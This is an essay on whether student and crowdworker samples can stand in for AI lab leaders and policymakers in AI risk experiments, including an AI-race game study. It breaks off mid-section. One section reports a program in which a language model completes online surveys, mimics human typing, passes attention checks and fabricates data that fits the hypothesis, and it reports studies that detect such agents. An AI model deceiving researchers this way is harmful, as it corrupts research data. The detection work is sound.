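# Student and crowd participants as stand-ins for expert decision-makers in AI risk studies

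## Why researchers use stand-ins, and what must hold for the findings to transfer

A stand-in sample is a group of people whom researchers study to learn about a different group, the target population. Psychologists have long studied undergraduates to learn about adults in general, and political scientists have studied students and voters to learn about ministers and generals. Researchers who study AI risk now do the same. Their conclusions often concern laboratory leaders, policymakers and AI researchers, while their participants are students, members of the public or workers on an online platform.

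The population of expert decision-makers is small. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for evaluating catastrophic risks and deciding whether to continue developing and releasing a model. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (outside trustees who elect members of the board) must approve the company's risk report whenever the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Even with the executives and the heads of the safety teams included, the whole group would probably fit in one meeting room.

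Researchers want to understand the decisions these people make. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

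People who make AI risk decisions are hard to recruit for experiments. They have little time for questionnaires, and confidentiality prevents them from describing unreleased models to outsiders. Even the risk reports that Anthropic publishes can contain redactions. An independent party reviews a report on a highly capable model if the redactions are significant, and since April the trust has also been able to request outside review itself (Anthropic, 2026). There is also no list of the people who make these decisions from which to draw a random sample, so a researcher ends up with whoever replies and cannot say how they differ from those who did not.

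Students and online workers, by contrast, are easy to find and cheap. Researchers call such a group a convenience sample, meaning that they chose its members for being easy to reach and that the group represents no defined population. Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015), in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, put the price of one survey experiment on a representative panel of about 1,200 Americans at more than $15,000. They ran comparable studies for about $500 each on Mechanical Turk, a platform where crowdworkers do short online tasks for pay. Students often take part for course credit and cost even less. One drawback of crowdworkers is that many have already taken part in a large number of studies. In one set of Mechanical Turk data from 2011 to 2013, the median worker reported having taken part in 300 academic studies, 20 of them in the previous week.

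The best-known criticism of using student participants came in 1986, when the psychologist David Sears argued in *College Sophomores in the Laboratory* that social psychologists had built their view of human nature on a narrow base of undergraduates. According to Basil's *Student Samples in Research*, Sears worried that students may have a less settled sense of self, a stronger need for peer approval, better cognitive skills than most adults, and a greater readiness to comply with authority. Each of these traits could matter in AI risk studies. A student with no fixed opinion about advanced AI may swing further after reading one alarming paragraph than a laboratory director who has argued about the subject for years, and a compliant student may follow an AI system's advice more often than an officer would. Sears offered these traits as reasons for caution, without data showing that student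 results had misled anyone, and he did not reject student research wholesale.

### Levels and treatment effects

In much of the debate over student samples, people confuse levels with treatment effects. A level is a group's average answer, such as its median estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. A treatment effect is the change in an answer caused by something the experimenter randomizes, such as whether participants first read about a recent safety failure.

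Stand-ins are a poor basis for estimating how common a behavior is in another group, or how high that group would rate a risk. Basil gives the example of the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the American presidential election. The magazine had sampled people who owned a telephone or a car, and they were richer and more Republican than the electorate. A student sample would be a poor way to estimate how many American adults go to church, and a crowd's median estimate of AI risk is no better as a guide to what the leaders of AI laboratories believe.

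Relationships between variables can be more stable across samples. Basil and colleagues studied reactions to the death of Princess Diana in a student sample, a web sample and a random telephone sample. The samples differed in age, gender and how strongly people identified with Diana, but in all of them, people who identified with her more strongly were keener to watch her funeral. The strength of this link was statistically the same across the samples. The study was a survey without random assignment. Experimenters have a stronger case because random assignment removes the worry that a hidden difference between treated and untreated participants produced the result. But it does not show whether other people would have reacted the same way, which is a question of external validity (how far a finding holds for other people, tasks and settings).

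### When a sample misleads

Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, a working paper that became a book chapter in 2011, gave the question of other people a precise form. In a slightly simplified notation, suppose that a person's answer is

answer = a0 + a1·Z + (b1 + b2·Z)·T + chance variation

Here T is 1 for participants who receive the treatment and 0 for the rest. Z is a moderator, a characteristic that makes the treatment effect larger or smaller. The term a1 shifts people's answers by the same amount whether or not they receive the treatment. The treatment effect for one person is b1 + b2·Z, and the average effect in a sample is b1 plus b2 times the sample's average Z. An average effect from a stand-in sample is therefore misleading when b2 is not zero and the sample's average Z differs from the target population's. If b2 is zero, the average effect is the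 same however unusual the sample is.

In a hypothetical study, participants rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they would support delaying the release of a new AI model. Half of them first read about a safety failure in a similar model. People who know the field may have already taken such failures into account, so the example assumes that reading about the failure raises support by 20 - 15Z points, where Z is knowledge of AI from 0 to 1. The increase is 20 - 15 × 0.2 = 17 points in a crowd with average knowledge of 0.2, but only 20 - 15 × 0.9 = 6.5 points among experts averaging 0.9. A researcher who used the crowd's result as a forecast for experts would overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.6.

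If b2 is zero and everything else stays the same, both groups move by 20 points. The crowd might go from 50 to 70 and the experts from 30 to 50. Despite the large difference in levels, the crowd's results would still show the correct effect for experts.

Druckman and Kam made the same point by simulation. They modelled the effect of a persuasive message on three samples of 200 people, scoring how settled each person's opinions were from 0 (unsettled) to 1 (fully settled). In the student sample, 90 per cent scored 0 and 10 per cent scored 1. A sample of party conventioneers had the reverse proportions, and a random sample of the public clustered around 0.5. When the message had an effect of 4 on everyone, the estimate was 4 in all three samples. When the effect fell from 5 for people who scored 0 to nothing for those who scored 1, the average effect was 4.5 among the students, 2.5 in the random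 sample and 0.5 among the conventioneers.

Druckman and Kam propose measuring the moderator and estimating b2 directly. When they did this, all three simulated samples, including the student sample, gave the correct values on average. They conclude that a student sample fails only where the effect varies between people and the researcher either ignores this or has a sample in which the moderator barely varies. They think such cases are less common than critics suppose, and that critics should bear the burden of proof.

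The condition about variation deserves more weight in AI research than it gets in their account. If everyone in the invented crowd had AI knowledge of exactly 0.2, the researcher would observe only an effect of 17 points. Many pairs of b1 and b2 would fit that observation equally well but imply very different effects among experts.

| b1 | b2 | Effect in the crowd (Z = 0.2) | Effect among experts (Z = 0.9) |
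|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 20 | -15 | 17 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 5 | 17 | 20.5 |

A larger crowd does not help, because adding people whose knowledge is 0.2 only makes the estimate of 17 more precise. The problem remains when knowledge varies only a little. Suppose the crowd has 1,000 members, half of them treated, and answers have a standard deviation of 20 points around their expected value. If knowledge has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of b2 (the typical size of the error in estimating it) is about 4 points, and a true value of -15 is easy to detect. If knowledge has a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is about 25 points. The researcher will then most likely find no significant moderation and may report, in good faith, that knowledge of AI makes no difference.

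Druckman and Kam's simulated students avoided this problem because 20 of the 200 had fully settled opinions, which gives the moderator a standard deviation of 0.3. It is fair to assume such variation when the moderator is party loyalty or interest in politics, but much less fair when it is experience of running an AI laboratory. A crowdworker with a perfect score on a ten-question quiz about AI has still never decided whether to release a model. To estimate the effect on experts from crowdworkers, a researcher must assume that the relationship found among them stays linear at levels of experience that none of them has.

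In 2006, Mintz and colleagues gave students and military officers the same counterterrorism exercise. The groups differed on average in their choices and in how they reached them, and the researchers concluded that student samples are often inappropriate. Druckman and Kam thought this premature. They argued that average differences alone do not show why the groups differed, and that the researchers should have tested expertise, age, accountability and gender as possible moderators. They are right about the method, but students who vary in age and gender hardly vary at all in accountability for military decisions, so the student data alone could not have explained the differences.

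### What comparisons with population samples have found

Researchers can check whether b2 is usually near zero by running the same experiment on two kinds of people. Mullinix and colleagues did so in late 2012 with three experiments on framing, the practice of stressing one aspect of a political issue to shift opinion. The issues were student debt, a hate group's right to hold a rally, and an immigration bill. They used a representative national sample and four convenience samples: undergraduates, university staff, Mechanical Turk workers and voters leaving polling stations. The students, staff and crowdworkers reproduced the national result in all three experiments. The voters reproduced it only for student debt. On the rally they showed no significant effect, possibly because people who had just voted were already so tolerant of it that the free-speech argument could do little to increase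 their tolerance.

In a second study, the same team used Mechanical Turk to repeat 20 experiments from a national programme. Of 36 treatment effects, 29 matched in direction and statistical significance. The two samples never gave significant effects in opposite directions.

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, then asked why the agreement was so good. People might react much alike, or they might react differently but in ways unrelated to who ends up on Mechanical Turk. Using 27 pairs of experiments with 101,745 responses, they estimated effects separately for 16 subgroups by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. Of 393 comparisons of the same subgroup across the two samples, 59 differed significantly, and none showed two clear effects with opposite signs. Within a single experiment, the effects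 for most subgroups were close to the overall average. The researchers concluded that people mostly react alike, which in the notation above means that b2 was small for the characteristics they could measure.

This is good evidence, and for research on public opinion it answers much of Sears's objection. It only partly transfers to AI risk. The six characteristics do not include professional knowledge, and the highest category of education was graduate school, which puts AI researchers and dentists in the same group. Most of the experiments concerned social and political attitudes, where few people have any special training. The authors also warn against assuming that any convenience sample is good enough for any treatment.

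Studies closer to the decisions that governments face have slightly more mixed results. *Student Samples Vary Demographically but Produce Similar Experimental Effects* summarises a 2019 paper in which Danielle Lupton ran one experiment on bargaining between states in a crisis with students at three universities. The student bodies differed a good deal in composition but reacted alike to most treatments. Their reactions differed when the treatment told them what kind of regime the other state had. Basil also cites Peterson and Merunka, who compared four dozen samples on questions of ethics and found differences in the relationships between variables as well as in the averages. On some topics, then, findings from one group of students may not hold even for another group of students.

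### Person, task and setting

These comparisons all change the participants and keep the rest of the experiment the same, or nearly so. Coppock and colleagues say they held treatments, outcomes and setting constant, and did not ask whether the processes in the experiments are the ones that matter outside them. For AI risk, it helps to separate three gaps between a study and a real decision.

The formula describes the difference between stand-ins and the decision-makers they represent. Decision-makers know more, have had different careers, and may have heard the experimenter's argument many times. In Druckman's survey about a proposed casino, an argument about its economic benefits did not move attentive respondents, probably because they had already heard it in the public debate. A laboratory leader who reads a one-paragraph case for slowing down is likely to be in the same position.

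Participants in a typical online study read a short description and make one choice within a few minutes. A decision to delay training takes far longer, and the people making it can ask for more tests, consult lawyers, or change the question. Small freedoms like these can alter results. Druckman and Kam describe work by Arceneaux and Johnson, who let participants in communication experiments choose whether to receive a political message and found that the message's effects shrank considerably.

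The settings also differ in their stakes, in the colleagues involved and in the people to whom the decision-maker must answer. A participant in an online study who chooses badly loses at most a small bonus. Amodei had to think about a board, a trust, employees, competitors and his public record. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei had published an essay in September calling for a slowdown in AI development. A chief executive who races ahead after saying that in public faces consequences that a student in a laboratory does not.

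An experiment in which online participants play AI companies in a race differs from the real decision in its people, its task and its setting. Recruiting experts closes only the first of these gaps. A laboratory director who fills in a ten-minute questionnaire is still making one quick choice alone, with nothing at stake, and may give an answer that colleagues or shareholders would have blocked. Paired experiments, such as those Joshua Kertzer pooled in a meta-analysis of political elites and the public, have the same limit. They give one task to both a stand-in sample and an elite or expert sample, and if the two groups agree, the researcher learns only that the choice of people mattered little for that task in that setting.

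This makes it hard for researchers to decide where to spend their money. Students will sit through a two-day team exercise with a prize for the best result and a panel to which they must justify themselves, but most experts will not. The student exercise may well give better evidence of how accountability changes a group's willingness to take risks, provided there is some reason to think that expertise does not alter the effect.

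## Online participants playing AI companies in a race

Some researchers study competition between AI developers by having members of the public act it out. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and paired them to play companies competing for technological supremacy. The researchers wanted to know whether people cut corners on safety because the risk is small, because they like taking risks, or because of how the race is going. They concluded that it is mainly how the race is going, and that policy should therefore aim to reduce competitive pressure in AI development. This advice concerns laboratories and governments, but the evidence for it comes from 338 online participants who each played one short race for a prize of £2.

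### The rules and the incentives

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Each choice also earns a small payoff in experimental units worth 2p each. If both players choose Safe, they get 1 unit each, and if both choose Unsafe, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. In any single round, Unsafe therefore moves a company further and earns more, whatever the rival chooses.

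The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The researchers mistakenly told participants in the instructions that the average was ten, and noticed the error only when analysing the data. Whoever has taken more steps at the end wins 100 units, and tied players get 50 each.

Choosing Unsafe carries no penalty until the end of the race, when a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is a fixed maximum (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds has a 60 × 3/9 = 20 per cent risk of a setback. Losers face no setback and keep their round payoffs, however often they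 chose Unsafe.

Suppose a race lasts exactly nine rounds. Two players who always choose Safe earn 9 + 50 = 59 units each. If one of them opens with Unsafe and then always chooses Safe, that player stays half a step ahead and wins outright, earning 2.4 + 8 + 100 = 110.4 units, while the rival earns 8.6. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, the chance of a setback is 60 × 1/9, or about 6.7 per cent, so the first player's expected payoff is about 103. Averaging over the random length of the race lowers this to about 102, because one Unsafe round is a larger share of a short race.

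The same arithmetic gives the expected payoffs for other ways of playing a nine-round race.

| Player | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | Always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
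| Unsafe once, then Safe | Safe first, then copies the player's last move | 59.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| Safe first, then copies the rival's last move | Always Unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

Fernández Domingos and Han find that always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a player facing an always-Safe rival can earn more by switching. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, one Unsafe move against such a rival earns far more than mutual safety. A rival who copies the player's last move removes most of this incentive. If the player opens with Unsafe, the copier does the same in the second round and ties the race, so the opener earns 56 units instead of 59 when the maximum risk is 60 per cent. But the copier can respond only in the next round, and from the fifth round on there is a one in five chance that the race ends first. At a maximum risk of 60 per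 cent, choosing Unsafe in round five and Safe afterwards therefore earns about 5 units more than staying Safe, even against a copier.

The last row of the table shows an odder result. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe stays half a step behind, loses the race and earns 16.6 units. The player faces no risk because, in this game, a company that comes second never has an accident, even if it cut corners. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, this is better than matching the rival from the start, which earns 6.8.

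### What the players did

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed a test of the rules five times. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices that 338 players in 172 pairs made from the second round on. The players' average age was 28.5. They chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and they expected a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe 56.4 per cent of the time at the higher risk and 55.8 per cent at the lower one, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

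The first of these null results is surprising, because a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about a 33 per cent chance of losing everything in one group and 51 per cent in the other. Perhaps the players cared more about their rivals than about the risk, or perhaps many of them paid little attention to the risk figure, although it was on their screens in every round. Both explanations fit the data. The difference matters for laboratories, because a company with staff who evaluate risks for a living would hardly overlook an increase of that size.

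The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time, though one figure caption reverses the difference. But the three groups played on different dates, from June 2024 to July 2025, so the researchers did not randomly assign players to risk levels. The mix of players also differed, with South Africans making up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality, sex, age and choice of gamble, the differences between the risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

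The findings in the paper's title and conclusions come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after their hypotheses had failed. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. In a model that included the previous moves and the players' positions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one, which would raise an even chance to about 70 per cent.

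The evidence on falling behind is weaker. In the simpler model, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. The sign changes only in a fuller model, where the association between position and play can vary with the previous moves. In that model, being ahead goes with less Unsafe play if both players chose Safe in the round before (p = 0.048, or 0.113 if the model leaves out the player's first move). If the player's own last move was Unsafe, the coefficients add up to a small association in the opposite direction. "Falling behind drives unsafe development" is therefore a strong title for a result that depends on the model and the player's last move.

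### Why these are associations

The rival's moves were not randomly assigned. A player inclined to choose Unsafe tends to provoke Unsafe moves from the rival and then choose Unsafe again out of the same inclination. In the data, the rival's move therefore seems to prompt the player's next one, even if the player ignored it.

Position has the same problem more strongly, because it is a record of earlier choices. To be one step ahead, a player must have chosen Unsafe two more times than the rival. Comparing players who are ahead with players who are behind therefore partly compares people who prefer Unsafe with people who do not.

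Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a second, preregistered model that gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play. In this model, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.28, from 0.61 in the fullest version of the main model, and just misses significance. One would expect a drop like this if part of the association came from pairs in which both players often chose Unsafe. The researchers say that their estimates should not be read as the effect of one round's action on the next.

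An experimenter could easily add a causal test by pairing participants with a programmed rival whose moves are random, or by giving a randomly chosen half of them a one-step head start.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that both researchers also worked on, refits the regression and reproduces the main coefficients to within 0.002. This confirms the arithmetic, but because the refit uses the same data, it does not test whether another group of people would play the same way.

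### From one player to a laboratory

Of the 338 players, 44 per cent were South African and 11 per cent Polish. Fernández Domingos and Han list six limitations of their study, none of which concerns who took part. The race is short and stylised, their theoretical model has only a few fixed strategies, and the risk is private. The central findings are exploratory, the experiment varied only the maximum risk, and earlier moves are not independent of what came before them.

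The researchers controlled for nationality and found no significant differences. But this control only tests whether one nationality chose Unsafe more often than another overall. It does not test whether South Africans and Poles react differently to a rival's move or to a higher risk, and those reactions are what must carry over to other people.

Participants' expertise is probably a bigger concern than their nationality. They had to pass Prolific's standard screening and the test of the rules, but they did not need to know anything about AI or have experience running an organization. The closing survey asked about familiarity with game theory and behavioral experiments but not about AI or business experience, so the study cannot show whether the effects differ with such experience. The researchers also did not run the game with a comparison group of professionals, as economists have done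 by having executives and students bid in the same laboratory auctions.

Each firm in the game was also a single player with two minutes per decision. In a real laboratory, someone who wants to skip a safety test has to convince colleagues, and at Anthropic some releases need the approval of the board and the trust. A group like this might be more cautious than a lone player, or less cautious if more of its staff worry about falling behind than about accidents. The experiment didn't test groups, so it provides no evidence either way.

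In the game, a setback costs the player a few pounds and harms no one else. A careless rival can harm a player only by winning the race. Much of the concern about AI races is about accidents that harm outsiders, including accidents caused by a trailing developer, so the experiment tests a different question.

The fifth limitation the researchers list, that the competition never varied, weakens their policy advice the most. Every participant had a rival, and every race had the same prize. Without a group that developed the technology alone, or raced for a smaller prize, the experiment cannot show how much competition increases Unsafe play. The researchers may well be right that weaker competition would make developers safer, but they assumed this when designing the experiment and did not test it.

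The study is best defended as a test of a mechanism in a formal model, not a prediction of what any firm will do. Han and others had earlier built mathematical models of an idealised AI race, in which players differ only in their strategies and not in nationality, profession or knowledge of AI. If such a model describes how anyone behaves under certain payoffs, then a 28-year-old on Prolific who plays for real money tests it as well as a chief executive would, and the model fails if Prolific users do not behave as it predicts.

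This defence works well for negative results. According to Pham and colleagues, the model in its standard setting predicts Unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 per cent at the three levels of risk. The observed rates were 64, 56 and 56 per cent. The players did not make the sharp switch to safety that the model predicts, and a study does not need laboratory directors as participants to show this.

This defence works less well for the positive results. The researchers chose the strategies in their final model after seeing the data, including one that opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival. The model fit best with added noise, which made the spread of strategies depend less on their earnings. The resulting model describes the 338 people it was fitted to. It made one new prediction, that behavior would differ more at low risk, and the 10 per cent group fits that prediction, subject to the caveat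 about the group's dates and nationalities. But the claim that laboratories copy each other's Unsafe moves assumes that laboratory leaders react to their rivals as the Prolific players seemed to. The defence requires giving up claims of this kind, but the paper's closing advice on the governance of technological races relies on them.

### Professionals in a longer game

Other researchers have had people closer to the field play out an AI race. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which four teams, usually of two or three players, act as the governments of the United States and China and as technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among a fixed list of AI technologies. Teams may act in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and a dice roll usually determines whether the most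 advanced AI is safe.

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 of these games, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or four to five hours each. Unlike the Prolific players, participants had time to argue with teammates and could negotiate with other teams.

The players were also better informed. In at least 10 games, more than half worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. But most were not laboratory staff. Four of the games took place at AI companies, 13 in university courses or student groups, and five at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where interest in AI risk is high. Even players who worked at AI companies may have been far from the leadership, and may have been assigned a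 different role in the game, such as the Chinese government.

The main patterns resemble the conclusions of Fernández Domingos and Han. When research was public, a race between the technology companies almost always developed. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it in their own work. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI. The facilitator gave the deploying team the option to delay in almost every game, but no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Some teams paused development earlier, and those games often ended better.

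That last finding allows a rough comparison of stand-ins with professionals, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report results by type of player. If no team delayed in any game, teams in the professional games behaved like teams in the student games on this one decision. Expertise may matter little when a race is nearly over, or the game may leave players little choice by then. The designers wrote the conditions for winning, made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, and set the game up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Any team that has spent four hours trying to win is also unlikely to stop at the last turn.

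Real companies can behave differently. Anthropic, for example, recently delayed training, putting caution ahead of speed. This does not directly contradict the finding, which concerns deployment.

The evidence from the 43 games is also weaker than you might expect from so many games. It consists of what three facilitators remembered and agreed on. They had helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. Nothing was randomized, and there was no comparison group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of this and describe the exercise as mainly a teaching tool.

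The agreement between the two studies therefore deserves only a little weight. They differ in their players, their length and what the players could do, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one sample explains the results. But both studies start from the idea of a race in which caution slows players down, and build that idea into their rules. A more informative test would run the same game, with the same written rules, for groups of students and groups of laboratory staff, and have observers score the decisions without knowing which kind of group they were watching.

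### When the participant may be a language model

A newer problem with online samples is that some answers may not come from people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built a program that completes online surveys on its own. One part reads the questions from the page and enters the answers. The other is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in most tests, which receives an invented age, income, education and home state and keeps a record of its earlier answers. The program imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and types its answers key by key, with typos.

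The program passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless participants. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. The most worrying result for experiments is that it could guess a researcher's hypothesis and produce data to match. Inattentive humans usually add noise, which makes a treatment effect harder to see, but a program that guesses the hypothesis can create an effect that no human participant shows.

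Westwood's tests show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that he treats very different things as the same. People who ask a chatbot for help with a written answer are common, and researchers have ways to discourage them. A program that completes a survey when someone gives it a link is easy to build. Running programs that keep accounts on a platform like Prolific for months without being noticed is much harder, and Rothschild and colleagues say Westwood did not show that this can be done. One of them works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal rejected their letter. The distinction is still sound, and later studies have tried to measure what Westwood did not.

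The most careful of these is *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026). Zhang, Walatka and colleagues gave a survey with 12 detection tests to AI agents, to members of seven online platforms, and to 211 people whom they watched fill it in. The observed group was essential because some of the tests caught many real humans. The researchers kept the five tests that worked and counted everyone who failed at least one.

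| Source of the answers | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People taking the survey in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

The figure for Prolific does not differ significantly from the one for in-person participants. Some of those who failed may have been humans who pasted in text or looked things up, and some agents may have passed, though the researchers think few did. Six outside experts built agents without knowing the tests, and none of those agents escaped detection. An expert who knew all the tests built one that did, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, for a survey that paid $1.

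A study funded by Prolific supports the same conclusion. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably did not write, compared with about 16 per cent of 400 responses from a 13th company.

These results bear on the studies that led researchers to accept Mechanical Turk as a source of participants. Mullinix and colleagues found that its workers reproduced results from national samples, but they collected their data long before such agents existed. Researchers who rely on that finding for a new study assume that the platform still has the same kind of participants. Mechanical Turk has also not accepted new customers since the end of July 2026.

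Help from a chatbot is harder to detect than a program that completes the whole study, and it is probably more common. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. This figure is an upper bound on this kind of cheating, because not everyone who copies a question passes it to a chatbot. Studies that ask participants to explain their view of an AI risk in their own words are the most exposed.

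The race game involves little writing, but its results would also change if language models played it. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the two-player race under the same rules. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for the human players. If 41 per cent of a sample played like GPT-5-nano and the rest like the humans, the average share of Unsafe choices would drop from 56 to 40 per cent.

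AI agents among the participants could also distort treatment effects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. If 6 per cent of the players in each group were agents like this and the humans ignored the risk, the groups' rates of Unsafe choices would differ by about 6 percentage points. The actual difference was 7.6 points. Fernández Domingos and Han finished collecting their data in July 2025, before Claude Opus 5 existed, so it cannot explain their result. Anyone who repeats the experiment now would need to check for such agents.

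## Students and professionals in the same laboratory games

For decades, economists have had students and professionals play the same game, a comparison that the race study lacked. According to Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, the first such comparison was in 1964, when Fouraker and colleagues had students and General Electric sales staff bargain under the same rules. None of these games is about AI, but they show how experienced people can behave in a task that a researcher has invented.

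### Construction executives who lost money

Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, ran auctions in which four bidders competed to supply an item, and the lowest bid won. The bidders didn't know what the item would cost to supply, but each received a private estimate within a known margin of the true cost, for example $12 either way. The winner earned the bid minus the true cost, and the others earned nothing.

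The bidder with the lowest estimate usually wins, and the lowest of four estimates is usually too low. With a margin of error of $12, it falls $7.20 below the true cost on average. If everyone bids $5 above their own estimate, the winner typically loses about $2.20. Economists call this the winner's curse. Bidders who fully allowed for it would add about $12 to their estimates, and the winner would earn nearly $5.

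Three sessions used economics students. The fourth used executives from local construction companies. They had worked in the industry for more than 20 years on average, and nearly all had long experience preparing bids. The researchers auctioned a supply contract rather than the purchase of an object to make that experience as relevant as possible.

The executives did no better than the students. The students lost 37 cents per auction on average and the executives lost $1.01, although correct bidding would have earned either group more than $5. The winning bid was too low to expect a profit in 66 per cent of the students' auctions and 67 per cent of the executives'.

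The session with executives had only five of them and 24 four-bidder auctions. A rough 95 per cent interval for their average result runs from a loss of $3.80 to a profit of $1.80. That excludes the profit from correct bidding, but it is wide enough that the executives could have done better or worse than the students.

The groups also responded differently when the margin of error rose from $12 to $24. The students went from losses to profits, while the executives' average loss grew from 57 cents to $2.77. Dyer and colleagues suspected that the executives were less worried about risk, at least over sums this small, and thought the similarities much more striking than the differences. That emphasis is fair if the question is whether experienced people fall for the winner's curse. For a researcher who wants to use students to predict how executives react to greater uncertainty, the difference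 matters more, because the levels were similar but the treatment effects had opposite signs.

One treatment effect did carry over from students to professionals. Later in the session, with two students added to make seven bidders, the experimenters announced the highest of the private estimates. In theory this should have lowered the winning bid by $1.60, but the bid rose by $2.91, as it had tended to do in the equivalent student auctions. The extra information probably showed overeager bidders that they were bidding too low.

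### How the executives stayed in business

A contractor who lost money on most jobs would go bankrupt, and these executives were successful. Some critics suggested that they had not taken the game seriously, but their bids followed their private estimates closely, and they asked sensible questions, such as "What is my overhead at this time?" The game had no overheads, but in the real industry, firms bid differently partly because some are busier than others, so a low bid does not always come from a mistaken estimate.

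Dyer and Kagel later studied how the industry works and interviewed people in it. *Bidding in Common Value Auctions* (1996) gives two main reasons for the executives' success. First, the industry has ways for contractors to escape the consequences of bidding too low. The 1989 paper mentions renegotiation and change orders, which are amendments to a contract after work has begun. This protection was only partial, since everyone interviewed for that paper could describe a project that had lost a lot of money. Second, executives had learned ways of evaluating jobs that were specific to their trade, which didn't help in a game that gave them one number and a margin of error.

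Experts may behave differently in an artificial task than they do at work. If the head of a laboratory's safety team and the average crowdworker give the same answer to a short scenario about a risky model, crowdworkers may be good stand-ins, or the scenario may have left out everything the expert knows how to use.

### Traders who reacted more strongly than students

Haigh and List expected professionals to show less myopic loss aversion than students, but found that they showed more. Most people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, and myopic loss aversion combines this dislike with a habit of judging results one at a time. *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2002), a working paper that became a journal article in 2005, compared 64 students with 54 people from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange.

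In each of nine rounds, participants could bet up to 100 units on a lottery. They had a one in three chance of winning two and a half times their bet, and otherwise lost it. Some participants saw the result after every round. Others had to place the same bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

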